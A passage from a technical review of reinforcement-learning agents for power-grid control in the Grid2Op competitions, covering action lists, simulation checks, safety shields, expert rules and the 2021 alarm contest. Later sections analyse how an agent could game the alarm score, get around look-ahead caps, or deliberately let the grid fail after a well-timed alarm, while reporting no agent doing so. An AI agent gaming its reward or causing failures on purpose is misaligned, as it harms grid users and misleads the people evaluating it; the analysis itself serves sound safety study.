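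The 36-substation grid has 66,810 such actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for grid-control agents, reports that a single large substation can have more than 65,000, so one substation can account for nearly all of them. General engineering rules therefore remove few of the larger grid's actions. Requiring at least two lines on every busbar in use cuts the list from 178 actions to 73 on the 14-substation grid, but leaves 65,985 on the 36-substation grid.

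Competition teams removed far more actions. The late-2020 contest offered more than 70,000 discrete actions, and Marot and colleagues report that all teams eventually reduced these to 1,000 or fewer. The table shows how many substation actions some leading entries kept, as compiled by van der Sar and colleagues.

| Entry | Substations in the grid | Actions kept |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST, winner in spring 2020 | 36 | 66,674 |
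| Baidu, winner of the robustness track in late 2020 | 36 | 732 |
| Huawei, second on the robustness track in late 2020 | 36 | 208 |
| Winner in 2022 | 118 | 2,000 |
| Second place in 2022 | 118 | 314 |
| Winner in Delft, 2023 | 118 | 1,516 |
| Artelys, 2023 | 118 | 500 |

KAIST excluded only substations with five or fewer pieces of equipment. The survey calls this "mask reduction", although the excluded substations are the same whatever the state of the grid. KAIST could keep so many actions because its neural network did not score each arrangement separately. The number of outputs grew in proportion to the number of pieces of equipment, instead of roughly doubling with each added piece.

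Van der Sar and colleagues note that the agent in this design tended to find one effective layout and stay with it, because small changes in the network's output often did not change the action. An agent with tens of thousands of available actions may therefore use very few of them.

The team that won in 2022 had kept the full set of actions in 2021, to avoid losing useful ones, and finished third. For 2022 it cut the set to 2,000 actions and also added a controller for redispatching, so the smaller set may not explain the improvement.

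### How teams chose the actions

Huawei's team built its list of 208 actions with a search program. When a line was overloaded, the program simulated every available action and selected the one that most reduced the highest line loading. The team collected these actions from many simulated scenarios.

Much of the agent's performance came from this list. A program that only searched the shortened list scored about 40 to 45, according to Marot and colleagues, and the final learned agent scored 46.89. On the adaptability track, an expert system with no learning tried actions from an ordered list of 200 and scored 49.32, just behind Baidu's winning 51.06.

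On the robustness track, Baidu's agent normally chose from a list of 500 actions, but used a separate list of 232 when particular lines were disconnected. The third-placed team in spring 2020 selected 200 actions from experience and another 100 at random, and added line switching.

Later researchers extended Huawei's search to prepare for line failures. Their program simulated each action with the loss of each line from a chosen set, and searched for actions that kept the grid secure in every case. This increased the list from 208 to 508 actions. The resulting agent scored 49.12, about two points more than Huawei's, but they had also improved other parts of the agent.

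Marchesini and colleagues sampled actions in simulation for 72 hours and ranked them by how long the grid kept running when an agent used them. They then created sets ranging from the top 50 actions to the full list. Most actions had a high survival rate, so a limit of 50 excludes many usable ones. The ranking may also favour actions that barely change the grid, since these seldom cause a collapse even if they do little to relieve an overload.

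Teams often reuse one another's action lists. In 2021, the winner used Baidu's actions and the runner-up used Huawei's. Two later agents used the 2022 winner's 2,000 actions plus 30 more that RTE selected. If the original search missed a useful action, every agent that reuses the list will lack it unless someone adds it.

An agent with a short list of allowed actions can still act on many substations. In the late-2020 robustness test, Huawei's agent acted on 20 substations and Baidu's on 18, although Huawei's list was less than a third as long. Agents can also narrow their own choices during training. Subramanian and colleagues gave their agent 112 actions on the 14-substation grid, and it managed the grid by acting on only three substations. LearningRL, the 2019 agent with the most failures in the month-long tests, acted on only two.

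### Comparing action sets

Van der Sar and colleagues trained the same algorithm with four action sets on the 14-substation grid, five times for each set. They also gave these sets to a search program that simulates every available action when a line exceeds 95 per cent of its limit. The table shows the average share of each four-week scenario that the agents survived. The agents in the last column had also trained with attacks.

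| Actions available | Search program, no attacks | Learned agent, no attacks | Learned agent, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178: all usable arrangements | 100% | 85.7% | 6.2% |
| 133: no busbar with only one piece of equipment | 100% | 87.3% | 5.7% |
| 73: at least two lines on each busbar in use | 99.7% | 77.9% | 6.7% |
| 9: a selection from an earlier study | 52.1% | 56.2% | 6.9% |

Cutting the list from 178 actions to 133 did no harm when there were no attacks, but cutting it to nine greatly reduced survival for both the learned agent and the search program. The search program does not have to learn which actions work, so its failures suggest that the nine actions were often not enough.

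With attacks, the nine-action agent survived longest, but it outlasted the 133-action agent by only about eight hours in a four-week scenario. It also had an overloaded line in 1.13 per cent of steps, compared with 0.68 per cent for the 133-action agent.

The trade-off became clearer when the researchers combined the best settings from their other experiments and trained the agents for longer. The nine-action agent survived 8.65 per cent of the scenario and the 133-action agent 8.37 per cent, but the nine-action agent had overloads in 1.29 per cent of steps, almost twice the other agent's 0.69 per cent. The nine-action agent would rank first on survival alone, despite its more frequent constraint violations. Its main practical advantage was that it took half as long to train.

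The 73-action agent did better in the test without attacks when it was trained with different settings, so some of the gap between action sets may reflect how well the training settings suited each set.

Choosing well can be hard even from a very short list of actions. Marchesini and colleagues gave several standard algorithms the 50 top-ranked actions. On the 14-substation grid, one algorithm kept the grid running for 74 per cent of a month on average, and another for only 7 per cent. On a 36-substation grid with maintenance and an opponent, the first algorithm's figure fell to 6 per cent. They also trained agents on larger sets, but omitted results for the complete set because of the computing demands and the agents' limited performance.

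### What masks and short lists miss

A mask enforces only the rules its designers put into it. It does not calculate power flows, so in the five-action example it allows splitting substation 7, which is legal but could overload a neighbouring line. The actions on a short list may have worked well in past simulations, but any of them can be illegal at a particular moment, so the agent still needs a mask or some other check for waiting times.

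A mask also allows legal commands that exploit a loophole, such as disconnecting an overloaded line early to reconnect it sooner. Van der Sar and colleagues deliberately used this loophole in their research by testing a handwritten rule that disconnects lines after several overloaded steps. They cite the long wait after an automatic disconnection as the reason for the rule.

It was unclear whether the rule helped. Agents with the rule completed 81.4 per cent of attack-free scenarios, compared with 78.6 per cent for the baseline. When the researchers later removed the rule from their improved agent, its completion rate rose from 94.0 to 95.4 per cent. A mask could block such disconnections, but it might also block one that an operator would want in order to protect the equipment.

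Removing actions can leave an agent without a remedy it needs. The search program completed every attack-free scenario with 133 actions, but only 98 per cent of them with 73. The smaller set leaves out layouts in which a busbar depends on a single line. Excluding them is a sensible precaution against line failures, but in a few scenarios the program apparently needed one of those layouts to keep the grid running.

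A list of the actions a search program chooses most often can easily omit remedies for rare emergencies. Suppose a team simulates 10,000 overloads and keeps the 200 most frequently chosen actions. If an unusual combination of failures occurs three times and only one action resolves it, the program chooses that action just three times for those failures, and the list will probably leave it out.

Van der Sar and colleagues warn that a search that judges actions one at a time can also miss useful combinations. Suppose a line is at 120 per cent of its limit. Splitting either of two substations lowers it to 112 per cent, and splitting both lowers it to 95 per cent. If a third action lowers it to 108 per cent, the search always chooses that action, and neither split gets onto the list. The omission matters because agents do use sequences. More than a fifth of the action sequences of Baidu's agent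 in late 2020 were two or three substation changes in a row.

Organisers could check whether useful actions had been removed by searching the full set of actions in the scenarios an agent failed. The search program took about 0.37 seconds to test 133 actions on the 14-substation grid. At the same speed, testing all 66,810 actions on the 36-substation grid would take about three minutes, although each simulation would probably be slower on the larger grid. The search would be too slow for a contest that allowed 30 minutes of computing for 24 simulated weeks, but organisers could run it afterwards on a small number of failures.

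## Checking actions against a physical model

Because a mask does not calculate power flows, most successful competition agents also tested their actions with Grid2Op's look-ahead function before taking them. Researchers have built other safety layers that use a physical model to correct an action instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

### Simulating candidates first

The agent simulates each candidate action on the forecast for the next five minutes and discards any that would break a rule, overload a line or cut off a consumer. It then applies the best remaining action, usually the one that keeps the highest loading on any line as low as possible.

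Suppose a line is at 106 per cent of its limit. Splitting substation 4 would lower the highest loading on the grid to 97 per cent. Splitting substation 7 would relieve the line but push a neighbouring one to 112 per cent. The agent splits substation 4, even if its neural network ranked substation 7 first.

Entrants in 2019 differed in how much they used this check. LearningRL and Lebron James both finished every test scenario, but LearningRL applied its network's choices without using the look-ahead during the test. Lebron James used the look-ahead heavily, with a cautious set of rules that simulated the actions its network suggested and chose among them. Marot and colleagues compare this approach to the way human operators work. By late 2020, all of the top ten teams on both tracks simulated candidate actions. In their retrospective on the 2020 contest, Marot and colleagues describe validation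 by simulation as "a must-have".

Baidu's winning agent from that year combined learning and checking. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, describe a neural network that gives every action a probability. The 100 most probable actions become the candidates. The agent simulates them all, removes those that violate a constraint, and applies the one with the lowest risk:

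risk = the highest value of (current ÷ limit) on any line

The method would be ordinary reinforcement learning if it considered only one candidate action. Treating every action as a candidate would make the network useless and the search far too slow.

An agent that relies only on checking actions in simulation can score close to learned agents. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) compares agents on the 2022 competition environment. A greedy agent, which simulates its available actions and takes the one with the best immediate result, scored 37.91 on average. Four learned agents averaged between 37.13 and 41.81, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4.5 points. The best of these had a median survival time of 4.4 days, compared with 3.5 for the greedy agent.

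A greedy agent looks only one step ahead, and the organisers' greedy baseline in 2019 tended to get stuck in bad layouts. Xd, the best agent of 2021, planned up to four steps ahead. With 200 possible actions at each step, there are 1.6 billion four-step sequences, so Xd used a neural network to predict quickly how actions would affect the line margins and ran the full simulation only on the most promising sequences. According to Marot and colleagues' paper on trust, this search did not explicitly allow for uncertainty over the four steps.

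An agent can also test whether a remedy would still work if conditions got worse. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* includes sample code that raises demand and generation in small steps, up to 10 per cent, and selects the action that avoids overloads for longest. Another sample disconnects five chosen lines one at a time and selects the action that still works in the most cases. This is an N-1 check limited to those five lines.

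### Limits on time and simulation calls

The organisers limited computing time from the start because control-room operators have little time to decide. In 2019 an agent had to finish within 20 minutes to get a score, ten times as long as the do-nothing agent needed. Teams that relied on expert rules or tree search had to search less to stay within the limit.

The 30 minutes allowed in late 2020 had to cover 24 weeks, or 75 seconds per week. At the speed of van der Sar and colleagues' search program on the 14-substation grid, 75 seconds would allow about 27,000 simulations, so an agent with 100 candidate actions could check them all at about 270 of the week's 2,016 steps. The competition grids were larger and probably slower to simulate. An activation threshold let agents save their simulations for the steps when a line was near its limit. Entrants could also replace the default simulator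 with a faster one written in C++.

A time limit favours teams that write fast code. Since around the start of 2022, Grid2Op has let organisers cap the number of look-ahead calls per step and per episode instead, according to release notes that Safety CLI reproduces. Grid2Op raises an error when an agent exceeds either cap. Both caps are off by default.

With a cap of ten calls per step, an agent with 100 candidate actions would have to use its neural network to choose which ten to simulate. The documentation describes the caps as limits on one function, but Grid2Op has other tools for looking ahead. If calls to those tools do not count, a team could use them to get around the cap. No published account describes a team doing so.

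### Correcting a command

With power stations and batteries, a smaller version of an unsafe command may be safe. A projection layer looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed:

minimise ‖a − a₀‖² subject to g(s, a) ≤ 0

Here a₀ is the agent's proposal, a is the corrected action and s is the state of the grid. The function g measures how far the action would take each quantity past its limit, so a value of zero or less means the quantity stays within its limit. If the proposal is safe, the layer leaves it unchanged.

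Suppose a line carries 95 megawatts and has a limit of 100. Each extra megawatt from a nearby plant adds 0.4 megawatts to the line, and the agent asks the plant for 30 more. The line would then carry 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 107 megawatts. The largest safe increase is (100 − 95) ÷ 0.4 = 12.5 megawatts, so the layer cuts the request from 30 to 12.5.

The calculation depends on the factor of 0.4. If the true factor is 0.5, the corrected command adds 6.25 megawatts to the line, which reaches 101.25 and exceeds its limit. A designer who knew only that the factor was between 0.4 and 0.5 could use 0.5 and allow an increase of 10 megawatts. This would keep the line within its limit, but if the true factor were 0.4, the agent could have safely increased output by another 2.5 megawatts.

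With two plants, the layer must also divide the cut between them. Suppose a second plant adds 0.2 megawatts to the line for each extra megawatt, and the agent requests 30 megawatts from the first plant and 10 from the second. The line would carry 109 megawatts, 9 too many. The closest safe command is 12 megawatts from the first plant and 1 from the second. The layer cuts the first plant twice as much because each megawatt cut there relieves the line twice as much.

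The closest safe command may not be the cheapest, because the formula measures distance in megawatts and ignores prices. When switching alone could not clear an overload, the agent that Artelys entered in 2023 looked for the redispatching and curtailment that would relieve the line while minimising cost and carbon emissions. It did this by solving a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve reliably. If the solution for the current layout was unsatisfactory, the agent solved the problem again for the best layouts its topology component had proposed. It simulated the chosen actions before applying them.

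A control barrier function limits how quickly the grid can approach a limit. Let h be the spare capacity on the line, 5 megawatts in the first example. The designer chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and requires that

h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

With α at 0.4, the line must keep at least 3 of its 5 spare megawatts after the next step, so the plant can add only 5 megawatts in that step and 3 more in the following one. With α at 1, the line only has to stay within its limit at the next step.

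A "shield" usually means a layer that blocks an unsafe action and substitutes another. In Malik's Grid2Op experiments, the shield simulates one step ahead and blocks any action that would take a line above its limit. It then searches a short, prepared list of replacements for a safe one that differs from the proposed action in the fewest controls. Malik relates this to barrier functions, but the check doesn't restrict how quickly a line's load approaches the limit, so it corresponds to setting α to 1 in the barrier condition.

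### Results in power-system studies

Malik compared agents on the 14-substation grid under normal conditions, with 30 episodes of up to 200 steps.

| Agent | Average steps survived | Average highest line loading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 92% |
| Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 89% |
| Random actions, with shield | 102.1 | 96% |

The shield helped the learned agent last about 14 per cent longer. Random actions behind the shield did much worse than a learned agent without one, so the shield did not make up for poor decisions. Malik describes safety in this design as a "runtime invariant", a condition that always holds during operation, whatever the agent proposes. But the shield did not prevent every failure, even without the line outages that Malik added in other tests. The shielded learned agent averaged 187.6 steps, so some of its episodes ended before step 200.

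Malik also reports that the checks took negligible time compared with the environment's power-flow calculation. This is hard to explain if the checks simulate the grid for each candidate action, unless their simulation is much simpler than the environment's.

Most of the other results concern voltage on distribution networks, which carry power from the transmission grid to consumers. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) compares a group of learned agents that had a safety layer with two groups that had no layer and only lost reward for voltage violations. One of those two used the same learning algorithm as the first group, MADDPG. The agents with the layer had no measured violation cost throughout training. The other two groups started with high violation costs and gradually reduced them after about 500 episodes. The agents with the layer also learned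 faster, which the study attributes to the absence of violations and penalties during training.

*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) tests a less strict method. It combines a classifier that learns to separate safe actions from unsafe ones by a wide margin with recourse policies that help the agent recover. Together, these reduced the frequent violations that otherwise occur early in training. The method had better scores and fewer violations than the other learned methods in the study, and it outperformed the expert controller on some test cases. It still had an average constraint cost of 0.00235 per unit across the grid, where 1 per unit is the nominal voltage.

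*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building control, cites another study in which a projection layer left a larger error, with voltage violations of up to 0.0104 per unit, or about 1 per cent of nominal voltage. The review considers this acceptable in operation, where voltage may deviate by 5 per cent either way, but not negligible. It concludes that, without a fallback, such a layer cannot guarantee that every command is feasible. It also mentions a proposal to use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a given range, to find the worst cases and send them to a conventional solver.

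The methods can't be ranked from these figures, because the studies used different grids and measured violations differently. All three voltage results come from continuous commands, which are easier to correct than switching actions. Much less published evidence supports using a shield for topology control, and Malik's tests are short.

### What the guarantee depends on

A projection layer guarantees that its command satisfies the modelled limits if the model is exact, a safe command exists and the solver finds it in time. Any of these conditions can fail on a real grid.

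The model can be wrong even if its equations are right. In the example, the factor of 0.4 applies to one layout of the grid, and splitting a substation could change it to 0.5. A layer that corrects redispatching therefore has to recalculate its factors after every switching action. Forecasts are another source of error. In 2019 the organisers added random errors of 5 per cent to the forecasts of production and demand. If these led to a typical error of 2 per cent in a line's predicted flow, a line predicted at 98 per cent of its limit would exceed the limit about one time in six. Past bugs in the look-ahead also made some of its predictions wrong.

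Artelys's results give a rough idea of how much a change of model affects an agent's score. Its agent scored 66.24 on the original simulator and 61.74 on the more realistic one, a drop of about 7 per cent. Further training on the new simulator raised the score to 63.29, recovering about a third of the loss. The test covered the whole agent, so it does not separate the check's contribution to the drop from that of the learned part.

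A command can also pass a one-step check but make a later violation unavoidable. In the example, the corrected command brings the line to exactly 100 megawatts. Suppose rising demand adds 2 megawatts to the line in the next step, and the plant can reduce its output by only 4 megawatts. That reduction takes 1.6 megawatts off the line, which ends at 100.4, above its limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting an action as safe only if some series of later actions can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. Under this definition, the plant could add at most 11.5 megawatts if the rise in demand were the only further change. Finding all such actions for a large grid is much harder than simulating one step.

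Sometimes no command is safe. If the line already carries 103 megawatts and the plant can reduce its output by only 5, the line will still carry 101, which is above its limit. The projection formula then has no solution, and the designer needs another response. Malik's paper mentions a conservative fallback action but does not show that this action would be safe. Markgraf and colleagues exclude such states from their analysis by assuming that the agent always has at least one safe action.

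They also assume that the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that any blend of two safe actions is also safe. This ensures that only one safe action is closest to the proposal. Engineers often satisfy this assumption by using a simpler convex region inside the true safe set, which rules out some safe actions. Switching does not fit the assumption because a substation cannot be partly split.

A more thorough check, testing 100 candidates against the loss of each of the 186 lines on the 118-substation grid, would take 18,600 simulations. Even at the speed measured on the 14-substation grid, this would take about 52 seconds. A control room could run that check once every five minutes, but an agent in the 2020 contest would have spent most of its time for the week on a single decision.

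The designers also have to choose the right limits. Like the 2019 score, a check on line loadings doesn't account for disconnected lines. Malik's prepared replacements include disconnecting lines, which could remove the measured overload but leave the grid with less backup. The look-ahead would also allow the trick of disconnecting an overloaded line just before the protection does, if the other lines could carry its power for the next five minutes.

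### Learning behind a safety layer

An agent that trains behind a projection layer may not learn which actions are safe. In the example with one plant, the layer changes requests for 30 and 200 megawatts to 12.5, so both earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. Grid2Op's automatic trimming has the same effect.

The effect depends on where the layer sits during training. If it is part of the environment, the training algorithm has to learn by trial and error how the layer changes commands. Markgraf and colleagues describe the result as "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". Designers can instead make the layer the last stage of the agent's policy, so the algorithm can calculate how a change in the request would change the corrected command. But if raising a request from 30 to 31 megawatts leaves the corrected command at 12.5, the calculated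 effect is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the change. With two plants, it can still learn from changes that shift output from one to the other along the limit, but not from changes that only push further past it.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same for both designs. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the layer was part of the policy, but with suitable changes to training, that design could match or outperform the other.

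A common remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. A request for 30 megawatts is then penalized for a correction of 17.5 megawatts, and a request for 200 for a correction of 187.5, so the agent has a reason to request less. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained this way often outperformed those trained with a fixed penalty or none. They also cite a later study that found the same on real quadrotor drones.

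Baidu's competition agent checked its neural network's actions in simulation before they reached the grid. Because of this check, the team could not train the network by the usual method, which traces each weight's effect on the reward. Zhou and colleagues instead made many randomly altered copies of the network, ran each with the check in place, and moved the weights towards those of the more successful copies. Each round used 10,000 episodes and took about an hour on 500 processors.

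They also trained versions with different numbers of candidates, then tested them all with 100, so every version ran the same number of simulations in the test. Networks trained with more candidates still did better. They had therefore learned to propose better lists, and the extra searching alone does not explain the gain.

This training did little to teach the network to put the best action first. The check selects the lowest-risk action from the 100, so their order doesn't affect the grid, and the network's first choice could be poor or even forbidden without lowering the reward. Such an agent would probably do badly under a tight cap on simulation calls, or if the check failed and the software applied the network's first choice. Zhou and colleagues found that an agent trained with a single candidate performed about as well as earlier reinforcement-learning methods, but that agent had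 learned without a list of alternatives. Measuring directly how much an agent depends on the check would require training it with 100 candidates and testing it with one.

Malik proposes using the number of blocked actions to indicate how well an agent has learned to act safely. Under line outages, the shield often overrode the ordinary learned agent but seldom overrode the version with a separate high-level policy. The count is useful only if the test is demanding enough, because when every line is at half its limit, even an agent that has learned nothing about safety can go a whole day without a blocked action.

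## Expert rules and handing over to a human

Most winning agents consult their neural network only when a line is close to its limit. The rest of the time, hand-written rules run the grid. In their retrospective on the late-2020 contest, Marot and colleagues report that the leading teams all used such rules, and give three examples:

- Do nothing while every line is below the activation threshold.
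- Reconnect a line as soon as possible after maintenance or an attack.
- Return to the reference layout when the grid allows it.

The first rule also makes training easier, because the network no longer has to learn what to do when nothing is wrong. The other two are based on engineering experience.

### The order of decisions

Xd, the winner of the 2021 contest, combined a module of expert rules with a learned module, an emergency module and an alarm module. Going by the descriptions in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues and in the organisers' paper, it worked through a step roughly like this:

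1. Reconnect any line that has become available.
2. If no line is near its limit, move the layout back towards the reference or do nothing.
3. If a line is near its limit, simulate the switching actions that the neural network recommends.
4. If no single action clears the overload, look for a sequence of up to four.
5. If switching is not enough, redispatch power stations.
6. If the grid would still fail at the next step, simulate disconnecting lines.
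7. If an overload remains, send an alarm to the operator.

Learning enters only at the third and fourth steps. On a quiet day, the agent might never get that far.

Artelys built its 2023 agent similarly, and had it undo its earlier redispatching when the grid was calm. The 2023 contest allowed actions in three zones at once, so the agent could relieve an overload in one zone while restoring the layout in another.

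An agent that does nothing on calm days keeps costs down by following the production schedule, but it misses the chance to reduce energy losses on those days. This may be one reason no team in late 2020 won any of the 20 points for lower costs.

### How much the rules earned

Entries that controlled the grid without a learned policy did well in three successive years.

| Contest | Rank | How the entry chose its actions |
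|---|---|---|
| Late 2020, adaptability track | 2nd | Simulated an ordered list of 200 switching actions |
| Late 2020, robustness track | 5th | Used a similar expert system |
| 2021 | 2nd | Simulated 208 switching actions and took the best |
| 2022 | 2nd | Searched 314 switching actions and optimised redispatching |
| 2022 | 3rd | Simulated 1,000 randomly selected line switchings combined with redispatching |

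The expert system on the adaptability track came within two points of Baidu's learned agent. The expert system on the robustness track scored 41.38, against Baidu's 59.26, so learning seems to have helped much more when an opponent was attacking lines. Marot and colleagues conclude that these entries set bounds on what machine learning added. The team that came second in 2022 also tried reinforcement learning but could not improve on its search.

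All five entries relied heavily on simulation, so their scores overstate what simple rules can do. The baseline that only reconnects lines is a better measure. In the cross-test by Omnes and colleagues, this rule, which ignores overloads, earned 36 per cent of Baidu's score without attacks and 18 per cent with them.

### Testing the rules one at a time

Van der Sar and colleagues tested each rule on the 14-substation grid. The activation threshold had the largest effect. The table shows agents that trained with a threshold of 95 per cent and then ran with four different thresholds. The agents in the last column had trained with attacks.

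| Threshold in the test | Scenarios completed, no attacks | Time survived, no attacks | Time survived, with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.8% | 19.1% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 42.4% | 66.7% | 4.7% |
| 95% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 5.7% |
| 99% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 6.5% |

The neural networks are the same within each column, so the differences come entirely from the threshold in a hand-written rule. With the threshold at 80 per cent, the agents did slightly worse in attack-free tests than an agent that never acts, which survived 20.9 per cent of the time. Their networks had rarely encountered a lightly loaded grid in training, and their actions probably made its condition worse. Unfamiliarity only partly explains this result, because agents that both trained and ran at 80 per cent completed just 13 per cent of scenarios.

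The survey recommends a threshold between 95 and 99 per cent. Competition entrants mostly chose similar values, averaging 90 per cent on the smallest grid and 96 per cent on the largest. An operator might reasonably object to waiting until a line reaches 99 per cent, since losing a neighbouring line could then overload it immediately. For this reason, Van der Sar and colleagues expected early action to help against attacks, but the highest threshold did best under attack too. None of their agents survived attacks for long, so the result may not hold on a grid with more room to recover.

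The threshold also mattered less once the agents had other improvements. The survey's best combined agent completed 94.0 per cent of attack-free scenarios with a 99 per cent threshold and 96.3 per cent with a 95 per cent threshold. The lower threshold also cut the share of time with an overloaded line from 0.013 to 0.003 per cent.

The rule for reconnecting lines made almost no difference without attacks, because lines seldom went out of service. With attacks, agents used it three or four times per scenario. Agents trained with the rule survived 5.7 per cent of the time, but only 2.5 per cent when the researchers switched it off. Agents trained without it survived 3.8 per cent of the time, and 5.5 per cent when the researchers added it for the test, so almost all of the benefit was available without retraining.

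Agents could also come to depend on a rule. Agents that had never used the rule for restoring the reference layout completed 78.6 per cent of attack-free scenarios. Those that trained with it, restoring the layout whenever every line was below 90 per cent, completed 87.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the rule after training, these agents completed only 34.0 per cent. They had learned to make changes that the rule would later undo, so a team that drops the rule after training may end up with a worse agent than if it had never used the rule.

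Designers have added their own limits to this rule. The 2022 winner's code enforces a minimum time between restorations to stop the grid from switching back and forth. Another agent in the survey restores the layout only between 3 and 6 in the morning, when the grid tends to be more stable.

### The alarm contest of 2021

An agent can call a human as a last resort, and in 2021 the organisers made this part of the score because they thought operators could trust an imperfect agent that told them when to take over. In their paper on trust, Marot and colleagues describe a contest on the 36-substation grid, which they divided into three regions. At any step, an agent could send an alarm naming the region where it expected trouble.

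No human received the alarms. The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget, which changed at every five-minute step:

- After an alarm, the budget falls by 1.
- Otherwise it rises by 1.5 ÷ 288, or 1.5 per day, up to a maximum of 3.

An agent needs a budget of at least 1 to send an alarm. With a full budget, it can send three in a row, and the budget used for each alarm takes 16 hours to recover.

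An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed. The organisers considered anything later too late for an operator to study the problem, and anything earlier too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. If an alarm came m minutes before the failure, the printed formula gives it

marks = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| ÷ 25) × F

The area factor F was 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it did not. If several alarms counted, the agent kept the best score. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200, and finishing the week scored 100.

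The organisers' published results do not fit this formula. One agent received 24 marks for an alarm 15 minutes ahead, when the formula allows at most 20. Every published mark fits if the fraction |35 − m| ÷ 25 is squared, so the scoring software probably squared it. Squaring reduces the penalty for alarms near the ideal time, so an alarm 20 minutes ahead in the right region earns 64 marks instead of 40.

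The final score combined the alarm marks with the operating score, which used the cost-based scale from 2020:

score = 0.3 × alarm + 0.7 × operation

### What the alarm score rewarded

Without the budget, an agent could easily have gamed the alarm score by sending an alarm at every step and naming each region in turn. Whenever the grid failed, one of those alarms would have been for the right region and within five minutes of the ideal time, which would have earned at least 96 marks.

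The alarm budget rules this out, because an agent that sends alarms blindly can average only 1.5 a day. Each covers a 50-minute window, so together they cover 75 minutes, or about 5 per cent of the day. The agent would miss about 95 per cent of failures that came at random times and receive −200 for each. It would also have less budget left when it saw real signs of trouble.

The budget still leaves a smaller loophole open. An agent that expects a failure can use a full budget on three consecutive alarms, one for each region, and get credit for the right region without knowing which one it is. This can add about 30 alarm marks, or 9 points in that week's score. Neither of the two best agents could have used the loophole in this form, because both had rules that spaced out their alarms.

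A more serious problem is that a perfectly timed warning earns the same 100 alarm marks as survival, so only the operating score gives the agent a reason to keep the grid running. Suppose the agent earns operating points evenly over the week, up to 80 for finishing it.

| Outcome | Operating score | Alarm marks | Score for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the week | 80 | 100 | 86 |
| Fails at midweek after a perfect alarm | 40 | 100 | 58 |
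| Fails at midweek without a valid alarm | 40 | −200 | −32 |

Suppose an agent sent a perfect alarm 35 minutes ago and has no budget left. It can let the grid fail now and score 58, or attempt a rescue. If the rescue works, the agent finishes the week and scores 86. If it only delays the failure by an hour, the alarm no longer counts and the agent scores −32. The attempt raises the expected score only if its chance of success is above 76 per cent.

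An agent could deliberately cause a failure, for example by cutting off a consumer 35 minutes after an alarm. With one day left, finishing the week is worth only 8 points more than a perfectly announced failure, while an unannounced failure would lose about 90 points. Failing on purpose would therefore raise the expected score whenever the risk of an unannounced failure that day exceeded about 8 per cent. The two best agents failed without a valid alarm on about 2 to 3 per cent of the days they ran, so failing on purpose would not have helped them on an average day, but it could have on a difficult one.

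Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the weeks that the two best agents failed. They noticed no sign that either had let the grid fail in order to protect its alarm score, which they call reassuring. However, the agents had little opportunity to learn to do this. Xd's alarms followed fixed rules, and the runner-up's learned alarm component only estimated whether an alarm was appropriate and did not control the grid. The loophole remains open, although there is no recorded case of an agent using it. A stronger test would be to train an agent directly on the combined score, which no one has yet done.

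### How the two best agents used their alarms

Xd won with 57.45 points, and SupremaciaChina, an expert system, came second with 47.63. Alarms accounted for about 6 points of the gap and operation for the other 4. The top five teams ranked in the same order on alarms and on operation, so the alarm score did not change their ranking.

Each agent finished 16 of the 24 weeks and failed the other eight. Xd gave a valid warning before five of its failures, and SupremaciaChina before four. The marks show that only one of these nine warnings named the right region. Guessing at random among three regions would have got three right on average.

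In six of the seven other failures, the agent sent an alarm exactly 10 minutes ahead, which the scorer treated as too late. Many of these failures came right after an attack on a high-voltage line. In one February week, both agents sent an alarm at the same step, but SupremaciaChina kept the grid running five minutes longer than Xd. As a result, SupremaciaChina received 24 marks and Xd received −200, which made a difference of 67 points in that week's score.

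SupremaciaChina reacted quickly to overloads and had too little budget for an alarm 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for Xd. In one January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the failure, too early to count. It then made a long series of switching changes that took the grid far from the reference layout, and the organisers thought its actions no longer made sense. Xd got through the same evening with four actions and saved enough budget to warn of its own failure much later in the week.

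Xd sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and five of its failures had a valid warning. Most of the alarms an operator received would not have been followed by a blackout. Some may still have been justified, because the agent could have come close to failing, but the score does not distinguish a near miss from a false alarm.

In two weeks, both agents sent their last alarm at nearly the ideal time. The organisers first took this as a sign of good planning, but then noticed that the agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm if they could have.

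### Better agents are harder to warn about

The organisers also tested two alarm rules of their own on 24 month-long scenarios. The first sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack, and sent an alarm if losing any of them would cause a large enough overload. They paired each rule with an agent that does nothing and with an expert agent that simulates many actions. Neither agent completed any scenario, so each rule had 24 failures to predict with each agent.

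| Agent | Failures predicted by the first rule | Failures predicted by the second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 | 21 |
| Simulation-based expert | 10 | 13 |

An overload usually means that the passive agent will fail, so a simple rule that raises an alarm on overloads can predict most of its failures. The rule works less well for the expert agent, which clears many overloads itself. It raises unnecessary alarms for those overloads, and the failures that remain have more complicated causes.

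The alarm score therefore rewards predictability as well as competence. If the passive agent's 21 valid alarms had earned 60 marks each, its alarm score would have averaged 27.5, close to the third-placed team's 29.61 and well above the fourth team's 6.17. The comparison is rough because those teams ran on different, week-long scenarios. The 70 per cent weight on operation would still have kept such an agent far down the ranking.

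The second rule also depends on knowing which ten lines the opponent can attack. Operators have no such list, and checking every line would take more simulations and probably trigger more alarms.

### Alerts in 2023

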